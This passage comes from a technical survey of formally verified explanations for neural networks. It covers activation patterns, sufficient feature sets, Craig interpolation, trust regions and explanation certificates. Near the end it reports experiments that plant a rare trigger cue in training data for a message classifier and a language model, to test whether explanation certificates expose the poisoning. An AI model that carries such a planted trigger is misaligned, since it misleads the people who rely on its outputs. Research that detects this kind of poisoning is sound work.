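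The Prophecy tool automates this work. In the 2025 paper that presents it, Gopinath and colleagues allow conditions on a neuron's value, such as "at most 5.02", as well as on/off states. They use Marabou, a more recent verifier. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the box it searches, first by restricting the layer's values to those of one input and then by restricting the input itself. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only has to prove that the network gives one particular input the class it is already known to give it. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore check at which step it succeeded.

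The 2025 paper also applies the tool to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. The tool used a decision tree to find rules that predict from hidden values whether CLIP will classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. No verifier checked these rules. The rule for correct answers made no errors on the training images, but CLIP correctly classified only 67% of the test images that matched it. A rule that always predicted success would have done equally well, because CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images. With 263,168 hidden values per image and only 348 training images, a decision tree could easily find conditions that fitted by chance.

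### One pattern for each class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for a single activation pattern that most inputs of a class share. They start from the problem that certified balls are too small to cover new inputs. Two images of the same digit usually differ by much more than the small changes that can make a network misclassify one of them, so a ball small enough to exclude the misclassified images also excludes other real ones. Proofs about balls around the MNIST training images covered none of the test images.

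To find a class's pattern, they run all its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. The pattern fixes a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as off if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. With δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that have the same state for every image. Lowering δ adds neurons, which makes the pattern harder to match. For the digit 1, the effect on the test images was as follows.

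| Agreement required (δ) | Images of 1 that match, out of 1,135 | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 99%, Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every possible input matching the pattern. The pattern covers 959 test images, or 84% of those showing the digit 1. This figure applies only to that digit, although the abstract gives it as 84% of the data on MNIST. Across all ten digits, the 99% patterns matched 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, or 78%.

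Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input could match the patterns of two digits. They could construct such an input for any pair at 100%, but proved that none exists at 99%.

They suggest that the verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. It is better described as a definition of some inputs that this network classifies as 1. The proof covers every possible arrangement of pixel values, including images no person would recognise as a digit, and establishes only the network's output for them.

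The approach was less successful on CIFAR-10, where no pattern with δ = 1 existed. Geng and colleagues combined looser patterns with a limit on how far each pixel could change. At the largest limit they tried, 0.12, they verified three of seven photographs, and each proof excluded only one rival class.

### How many neurons the guarantee needs

The class patterns fix far more neurons than their guarantees require. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start from such a pattern and go through its neurons one at a time. They free a neuron, use Marabou to check whether the guarantee still holds, and fix the neuron again if it doesn't. One pass is enough because freeing more neurons can only add inputs that match the pattern, so a neuron needed early in the pass is still needed at the end.

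For three digits in an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the results were as follows.

| Digit | Neurons fixed before | Neurons fixed after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

In a smaller network that diagnoses breast cancer, shrinking the pattern for one class from 102 neurons to 31 raised its coverage of the test data from 81.4% to 95.4%.

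The verifier, Marabou, had five minutes for each question, and the procedure kept a neuron whenever time ran out, so some of the 480 neurons may remain only because Marabou did not have time to prove they could be removed. The definition of a successful proof allows the guarantee to cover either every input that matches the pattern or only matching inputs within a set distance of a reference image. The coverage figures count matching images, so they give the share of images with a guaranteed class only if the guarantee covers every matching input.

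Even if all 480 neurons are necessary, nobody could take in a list of 480 on/off states as an explanation. The procedure is much better at making the pattern more general than at making it readable.

No verifier can yet handle these patterns in VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, so Geng and colleagues used a quicker method to estimate which of its neurons matter. They altered images until the network misclassified them, then selected the neurons in the class pattern whose states had changed. To judge the result, they drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a standard technique, before and after masking every neuron outside the pattern in the fully connected layers. The two sets were almost identical, while patterns from other classes highlighted different parts of the image. Correctly, the patterns also matched none of the misclassified images tested.

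These heatmaps are weak evidence that the patterns explain VGG-19's decisions. They show that the selected neurons are enough to reproduce a picture of where the network is sensitive, but not that the pattern guarantees the class. They also provide little evidence for the reduced patterns in particular. For box turtles, the quick method kept 1,863 of the original 1,978 neurons, so the heatmaps before and after the reduction could hardly have differed much.

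### Patterns that restate the decision

A verified pattern is a sufficient condition for a class, but whether it is also informative depends largely on where its neurons are in the network.

In the two-input network, N₂₁ and N₂₂ can never both be on, and the network chooses class 1 exactly when N₂₁ is on. So "N₂₁ was on" is a verified pattern with a single neuron that covers every input that gets class 1, which makes it perfect by the measures of size and coverage. But it explains little, because it nearly restates the decision. The pattern "N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off" covers fewer inputs but explains more, because it traces the decision back to an earlier stage of the computation.

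Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that if the chosen layer is too close to the output, a layer property may span all the input properties for the class, which makes it uninteresting. They leave the choice of layer to the user.

Prophecy's own demonstration on MNIST has this problem. Gopinath and colleagues' full proof, which took 15 seconds, is of a rule for the digit 5. The rule concerns the last layer, which has ten neurons, one for each digit. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the neurons for eight of the other nine digits to be below limits of at most 1,778.3. If these neurons hold the class scores, as their number and position suggest, eight of the nine comparisons between 5 and the other digits follow directly from the rule. Only the comparison with 9, whose limit is 2,664, needs a verifier.

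A rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer, with 32 neurons, would have been more informative. Marabou ruled out six of the nine rival digits but ran out of time on the other three, and the rule matched only 18% of the relevant test images. The other example's rule was easy to prove and widely applicable, but it explained less.

### Several minimal patterns for one decision

A decision can have more than one minimal pattern. At (1, −2), "N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off" and "N₂₁ on" both guarantee class 1, and removing any neuron from either pattern would lose that guarantee. The two patterns share no neurons, so which neurons appear responsible depends on which pattern the search finds. That depends on the order in which the search tries the neurons.

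Geng and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal patterns may exist and consider any one of them sufficient. This is reasonable for proving something about the network, since any valid proof will do, but less satisfactory for explaining why the network decided as it did.

Their term "essential neuron" is misleading because, by their formula, it covers any neuron that appears in at least one minimal pattern. For (1, −2), this makes N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₂₁ all essential, although each is missing from one of the two minimal patterns. A stricter definition would count only neurons that appear in every minimal pattern, but here there are none.

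Choosing the smallest pattern doesn't solve the problem either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal" for circuits. In its example, a logical network has one minimal circuit with two components and another with one. Removing anything from either circuit would break it, but only the second is the smallest possible. The two-input network also has minimal patterns of different sizes, and the smaller one merely restates the decision.

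### Needed for the proof, but not the cause

Geng and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies that found only correlations between activation patterns and predictions. They describe the links they find between neurons and predictions as causal and verified. A proof establishes more than a correlation because it covers every input that matches the pattern, not just those in a dataset. But it doesn't show that each neuron in the pattern helped cause the decision.

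At the input (1, −2), the pattern "N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off" must include N₁₂, because (4, 3) would also match without it. But the earlier test of this neuron found that forcing it to output 1 while holding the input fixed leaves the decision at class 1. Its output would have to exceed 15 to change the decision to class 2. N₁₂ is in the pattern because of what the network does with other inputs, and whether it is off makes little difference at this one.

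Conversely, the same pattern does not fix the state of N₂₁, because the first-layer states already ensure that it is on. Yet forcing N₂₁ to output 0 at (1, −2) reduces class 1's lead to a tie. A minimal pattern can therefore omit a neuron that the decision depends on.

Removing a neuron from a pattern enlarges the set of inputs that the proof must cover. This differs from switching the neuron off in the network, which is an intervention because it changes the computation for a given input. A pattern proof involves no interventions.

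Gopinath and colleagues compare Prophecy with probing, which trains a separate model to find human concepts in hidden values and then needs a further step, such as an intervention, to connect those concepts with the output. Prophecy's rules already include the output, because each rule is a claim about which class follows from a pattern. A verified pattern is a complete answer to the question of what would have been enough to guarantee this class, but showing which neurons brought about the decision still requires the further step.

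### From neuron states to something people can read

The on/off state of neuron 31 means nothing to most people. Gopinath and colleagues accept that their properties explain a prediction only if people can understand those properties. Geng and colleagues argue that a small pattern should be easier to translate than a large one, but they leave finding the meaning of individual neurons to future work.

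One way to supply the meaning is to use the neurons to predict a named feature instead of a class. Feature-guided analysis, which grew out of Prophecy, does this with the same kind of decision tree. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a rule that predicts an image shows the digit 1 if one neuron's value is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested the method on new data. On MNIST, 99.6% of the test images that matched a rule had that rule's feature, and the rules matched 60% of the images that had the feature. The average rule had 23 conditions. However, for six of the ten digits, the rule begins with the matching neuron in the last layer, so it comes close to restating the decision. The feature "line" only means that the image is a 1, 4 or 7, so a rule for it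 doesn't show that the network detects lines.

Features that people would want to know about were harder to identify. Formica and colleagues also give the original results for a network that detects objects in road scenes. The rules for features such as moving pedestrians and parked vehicles were right 74% of the time and found only 32% of the cases, and none of these figures comes from a proof.

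Another objection is that a pattern applies to only one network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) raises it in arguing for its own specifications, which carry over to other networks and which experts can check against what they know. The objection matters to someone who wants to define correct behaviour in general, but it doesn't count against an explanation of one network's decision, because such an explanation ought to depend on that network.

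The most practical reply is to translate the pattern into ranges of the input features. Gopinath and colleagues offer two methods. For a closed pattern, they use linear programming to find a box, meaning a range for each feature, that fits inside the convex region. They make the ranges as wide as possible while ensuring that even the worst combination of values satisfies every inequality that defines the region. For "N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off", one such box has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and −1. These ranges are easy to read, but the box leaves out most of the region.

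For the aircraft network, the boxes gave statements about distances, angles and speeds. According to one, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the drone's own speed is between about 414 and 507, and the intruder's direction lies in a given range. The intruder's heading and speed are fixed at single values, so the box has no width in two of its five dimensions. Experts on the system confirmed that some properties found this way were valid and new to them. However, Gopinath and colleagues also drew boxes for patterns that they had failed to prove in 12 hours, so a box is guaranteed to hold only if its pattern was proved.

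For images, a box consists of hundreds of pixel ranges, which the researchers displayed as pictures with every pixel at its lowest or highest value. The boxes for a closed pattern contained images that looked alike, while the boxes for a layer pattern showed the same digit written in different ways. A developer can look for a feature the pictures share, but that feature is the developer's interpretation, and the verifier has proved nothing about it.

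The second method starts from one input and looks for a small set of its feature values that is enough to guarantee the pattern. It frees the features one by one and uses a verifier each time to check whether the pattern still follows. At (1, −2), for example, if x₁ is between −1 and 2, then x₂ = −2 alone ensures that N₁₁ is on and N₁₂ is off. In the aircraft network, at one input that matched a pattern in the second layer, the distance and the two angles were enough, and the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant. The experts confirmed this property too.

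*Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that one input may have several minimal sets of features, so these sets have the same ambiguity as minimal sets of neurons. But they are far easier to use, because they give explanations that don't mention neurons and that an engineer can check against knowledge of aircraft, such as "The network gives this advice at this distance and these angles, whatever the speeds."

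## Verified explanations that do not fix the activation pattern

A verifier can prove a statement about the input features, or about an explanation produced by another method, without fixing which neurons are active. The neurons can switch on and off, so the guarantee can span many activation regions.

### Sufficient sets of input features

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of input features that guarantees the prediction when those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. For neural networks, researchers usually let the other features vary only within a stated range ε. For an input x and a set S, the verifier must prove that every x′ gets the same class as x if

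- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, and
- |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every other feature j.

Gopinath and colleagues' two-input network assigns (1, −2) to class 1, and x₂ = −2 is enough for that decision as long as x₁ stays above −2. When x₁ rises past 2, neuron N₁₂ switches on, which changes the activation pattern but not the decision.

To find such a set, researchers usually free the features one at a time, as Gopinath and colleagues did to guarantee a pattern. Take a network with three inputs between 0 and 1, in which class 1 leads by

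ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5.

At (1, 1, 1) the lead is 1.5. If the free features may take any value from 0 to 1, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Free x₁. The lead never falls below 0.5, so x₁ stays free.
2. Free x₂ as well. The input (0, 0, 1) gives −0.5, so fix x₂ again.
3. Free x₃ along with x₁. The input (0, 1, 0) gives −0.5, so fix x₃ again.

The result, {x₂, x₃}, is minimal because neither feature is enough alone. But freeing x₂ and x₃ first leaves {x₁}, a single feature that is also sufficient. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe a three-feature case with the same structure. They also point out that features that are safe to free separately can be critical together. Here, freeing either x₁ or x₂ alone is safe, but freeing both is not.

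Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding a minimal one. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general neural networks, and researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Most methods therefore look for a minimal set instead. As with minimal patterns, the result depends on the search order.

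### When the verifier runs out of time

The procedure assumes that the verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. In practice it often hits a time limit first. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, build this into their definition. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier proves can vary together without changing the class;
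- counterfactuals, for which it finds an input that changes the class;
- unknowns, for which it reaches no answer.

The counterfactuals and unknowns together form a "verifier-optimal" explanation. Holding them fixed guarantees the class for every input in the range, regardless of the time limit. But the time limit does affect what the groups mean, because FaVeX lets the unknowns vary while it searches for counterexamples.

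De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-feature breast cancer classifier. The standard procedure fixes features 6, 7 and 9 because the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on the other two. The verifier also proves that feature 8 can vary safely. The new procedure treats feature 7 as an unknown and lets it vary too, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation grows to features 6, 7, 8 and 9.

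De Palma and colleagues regard the counterfactuals as more important to the decision than the unknowns. That is doubtful in this example, because feature 8 matters only when feature 7 also varies, and feature 7 is an unknown only because the verifier ran out of time. The example also conflicts with their formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any further feature harmless. Here the verifier had already proved feature 8 harmless.

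Earlier work could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, whereas the larger network in the table below has about 230,000. The table's figures are averages over ten images for the three-layer network and three images for the seven-layer one.

| Network and data | Range ε | Standard: pixels fixed | Standard: time | FaVeX's definition: counterfactuals + unknowns | FaVeX's definition: time |
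|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes | 160 + 94 | 10 minutes |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours | 207 + 249 | 74 minutes |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 hours | 210 + 252 | 19 minutes |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours | 467 + 266 | 1.8 hours |

Both columns of times use the FaVeX algorithm, so the difference comes from the definition. Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexamples, so nobody knows how many of the fixed pixels need to be fixed.

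The guarantee covers far larger changes than the tiny certified radii that Lee and colleagues measured on MNIST. In the seven-layer MNIST network, about 327 pixels can each change by up to 64 grey levels at once. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because De Palma and colleagues used networks trained to withstand such changes. The guarantee also allows no change in the other 457 pixels, so it covers another image of the same digit only if those pixels match exactly.

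The verifier still uses on/off states in its proof. When it can't answer a question directly, it picks a neuron that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. The explanation covers both cases, so its user never sees the states. FaVeX reuses these case splits from one question to the next and starts each search for a counterexample near the previous attempt. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, its improvements cut the average time from 345 seconds to 26.

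The order in which features are tested can matter more than any of this. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, an older ordering rule left 852 pixels fixed on average, while FaVeX's rule left 287. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid choosing an order in advance. They calculate an upper limit on how much each feature could reduce the class's lead, then free a whole batch of features whose combined effect is small enough to preserve that lead. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, their method fixed 322 features on average in 7.4 seconds, while an established tool fixed 338 in 185 seconds. Their sets are minimal only relative to their approximate verifier, since a more precise one might free more features.

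They also argue that a smaller explanation is strictly better, since the verifier already guarantees fidelity. Smaller explanations are easier to read, but size is a poor guide to what the network relied on. In the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), the rule ranks {x₁} above {x₂, x₃}, although the two hidden neurons each contribute exactly 1 to the lead.

### Conditions on inputs from Craig interpolation

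A set of fixed values can't express a relationship such as "x₁ is greater than x₂". *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses logical formulas over the input features. A formula is a space explanation of class c if the network assigns class c to every input that satisfies it.

They find these formulas by Craig interpolation. If two statements A and B can't both be true, a Craig interpolant is a statement I that

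- follows from A,
- contradicts B, and
- uses only the variables that A and B have in common.

Let A state that the input equals a particular example, and let B combine the network's equations with the claim that the decision is not class c. A and B share only the input features, so the interpolant I is a condition on the input. The example satisfies I because I follows from A. Every other input that satisfies I must also get class c, because I contradicts B.

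At (1, −2) in the two-input network, A is "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2". One interpolant is "x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ < 0", which guarantees class 1 across parts of two activation regions. Another is A itself, which guarantees class 1 only at the original input. A logic solver proves that A and B conflict, and an interpolation algorithm then extracts an interpolant from the proof.

Labbaf and colleagues tested this on networks that predict heart attack risk (13 features), obesity level (15 features) and handwritten digits (784 pixels). For the heart data, they also computed sufficient sets of features and interval explanations, which give each feature a range.

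| Explanation | Features that can vary | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient features | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

A single solver call was enough to produce a region in which every feature could vary. Labbaf and colleagues compared these regions with the interval regions and found that neither kind contained the other. Interpolating from an interval explanation instead of a single example always gave a larger region than the intervals alone.

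They didn't compare their regions with activation regions, but the lengths of the formulas suggest a close connection. Most of their algorithms returned 51 conditions for the heart network, which has 50 hidden neurons and one rival class, and 209 for the digit network, which has 200 hidden neurons and nine rival classes. Both totals equal one condition per hidden neuron plus one per rival class, the same as in a region explanation before anyone removes redundant inequalities.

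One would expect this if the solver's proof works out each neuron's state in turn. For example, an interpolant at (1, −2) could guarantee that N₁₁ stays on by requiring anything from x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3, which keeps the neuron's sum at least as high as it is at that point, to x₁ − x₂ > 0, the region's own inequality. If the proofs do work this way, the unreduced formulas for networks with one hidden layer would describe all or part of a single activation region.

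Once the solver deletes conditions that the class guarantee doesn't need, the formula can cover inputs outside that region. For the heart network, the formulas from three of the algorithms shrank from 51 conditions to between 4 and 6 on average, in 8 to 17 seconds. This resembles removing neurons from a pattern, except that the user reads relationships between features instead of neuron states. For the digit network, the reduction of these formulas ran out of time. A condition with 209 inequalities over 784 pixels is no easier to read than a region explanation.

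Labbaf and colleagues argue that the relationships are meaningful because they come from a proof of the classification. But the solver constructed that proof, and the network didn't use it to reach its decision. Different algorithms also extracted very different conditions for the same decisions on the heart data. One returned only the original example, while another returned a region that filled the whole plot when projected onto two features.

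The method can also plot two features while holding the others fixed. One plot shows high heart attack risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. Labbaf and colleagues find that some of these relationships resemble real-world ones. But high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor, so this plot is better read as a finding about the network than about heart attacks. A proved condition is useful to a doctor because it can expose a rule that looks wrong.

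### Trust regions for an existing explanation

Sufficient sets and space explanations guarantee the class. A different approach takes an explanation from any method, such as LIME, and asks how far it remains accurate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. They measure fidelity as

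1 − |model's output − explanation's prediction|.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x), and the explanation at x = 0.5 is its local linear map, x. The certified radius is 0.5 because the neuron switches at zero. With a threshold of 0.75, the trust region allows some error, so it extends past the activation region to x = −0.25, where the map is wrong by 0.25. Its half-width is therefore 0.75.

An explanation can have a trust region even if it includes no features. For example, the constant prediction 0.5 is within 0.25 of the same network's output from x = 0.25 to x = 0.75. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that certifying ordinary robustness is the special case of their problem in which the explanation is constant. A large trust region is therefore good evidence that an explanation predicts the output, but weaker evidence that the features it includes matter.

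The method needs only the model's outputs. It samples inputs from a cube, checks the explanation's fidelity at each, and enlarges or shrinks the cube accordingly. The most elaborate version samples more heavily around the points where fidelity looks worst. Since the samples can't cover every input, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. For Q uniform samples, the chance of missing a serious violation is at most e^(−QF), where F is the share of the sampled region with fidelity close to the worst value. With 10,000 samples and F = 1/1,000, that chance is at most about 0.005%. With F = 1/1,000,000, the bound is 99%, which is too high to be useful. F is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the samples.

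In a synthetic test with ten features and a true half-width of 0.1, two of the three sampling strategies found 0.1 with 10,000 queries, but the third overestimated it, averaging 0.117. On a dataset of credit applications, LIME explanations for inputs inside a trust region shared an average of 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for inputs outside.

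If a ReLU network's weights are available, a proof that covers every input is possible in principle. The gap between the network and a linear explanation is linear on each activation region, so linear programming can find its largest value there. This is difficult in practice because a cube of useful size may cross an enormous number of regions.

Some other guarantees that sound absolute are also statistical. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that select features and hide the rest from the model. An explanation is "hard stable" if revealing up to r more features never changes the prediction, while "soft stability" measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, the parts of a photograph selected by LIME kept the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more parts changed it to "coral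 reef". The paper proves that 150 random trials are enough to estimate soft stability to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however large the model. It also offers a test for hard stability, but passing the test shows only that violations are probably rare. Ruling them out would take an exhaustive check or a proof.

### Can certified predictions vouch for an explanation?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that no check on a model's predictions can establish that its reasons are sound. Their proof uses a feature v that is zero in all the data available for certification. One model computes x − 1 and another computes x − 1 − 8v. They give identical predictions on those data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. But their sensitivities to v are 0 and −8, and they can disagree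 when v is nonzero.

The theorem is sound, but it covers only checks that depend on the distribution of inputs, labels and predictions during certification. Shakhovska and colleagues also include certified robustness in this class, which is too broad because a verifier can prove statements about inputs that never occur in the data. At x = 2 and v = 0, the first model's decision stays the same within a distance of 1, but the second model's does so only within about 0.12. Their sufficient explanations also differ. If v can vary from 0 to 1, fixing x is enough to guarantee the first model's decision, but the second model needs v fixed too. The verifier would miss the difference between the models only if the range of inputs it checked kept v at zero.

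In their experiments, they trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages would spread widely, and planted a rare cue in the training messages. As they planted the cue in more messages, the share of messages that an attacker could get misclassified rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%. The drift of the model's sensitivities from a trusted reference also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale. This is useful evidence that explanations can reveal a problem that accuracy hides. But their own limit for acceptable drift is 0.20, so the certificate would not have failed.

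In a similar test on a language model, neither the predictions nor the explanations on clean text revealed the planted trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues present this as a limit of the method, because the texts they explained did not contain the trigger.

Their explanation certificate is also probabilistic. It relies on conformal methods, which use held-out examples to set a limit that a chosen share of new cases should fall within, provided the new cases come from the same source. The certificate measures drift from a reference, so a model that had relied on a bad cue from the start would show no drift.

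### The same guarantees for different computations

The table compares these approaches with the explanations that fix neuron states.

| Explanation | What stays fixed | What is guaranteed | Size of the region | What the user reads | What remains unproved about the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region explanation | All neuron states | One linear map, for every input in the region | Often contains one known input | Weights, constant and inequalities | The steps between input and output |
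| Partial pattern | Some neuron states | The class, for every input the proof covers | Can contain most known images of a class | A list of neuron states | Whether those neurons caused the decision |
| Sufficient features | Some feature values | The class, for every input in the range | Wide in some directions, flat in others | A set of features | How the network combines them |
| Space explanation | A condition on the input | The class, for every input that meets it | Varies with the algorithm | Relationships between features | Whether the network checks that condition |
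| Trust region | An existing explanation | Fidelity above a threshold, with an estimated probability | A cube found by sampling | The explanation and the cube's width | Whether the explanation matches the mechanism |
| Explanation certificate | A reference set of sensitivities | Limited drift, with a stated probability | Operating conditions, not a set of inputs | Pass or fail | Whether the original reasoning was sound |

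A bigger region would not fill the gaps in the last column. Sufficient features, space explanations and trust regions all concern the relationship between inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function share every such guarantee. For inputs between 0 and 1, the three-feature network gives the same result as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ReLU(1 − x₂ − x₃) − 1.5.

In both networks, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are the minimal sufficient sets at (1, 1, 1). One neuron in the original carries x₁ alone, but no neuron in the second version does, so the sufficiency of {x₁} does not show that a network processes x₁ separately. The networks also respond differently when one neuron is forced to output 0. In the original, class 1 stays ahead by 0.5 whichever neuron is forced. In the second version, forcing the first neuron puts class 1 behind by 1.5.

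Sensitivities don't distinguish these two networks either, because a sensitivity is a slope of the function and both networks compute the same function. Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless describe sensitivities as structural information about how a model decides.

To close this gap, the verifier has to examine the hidden values. Hadad and colleagues do this for circuits in vision models. They prove that a circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, and that it still agrees when the values patched into the rest of the network vary within a range. Such a proof tests a claim about which parts of the network are enough for the behaviour, which a guarantee about only inputs and outputs can't do. It doesn't show that no other circuit would pass.
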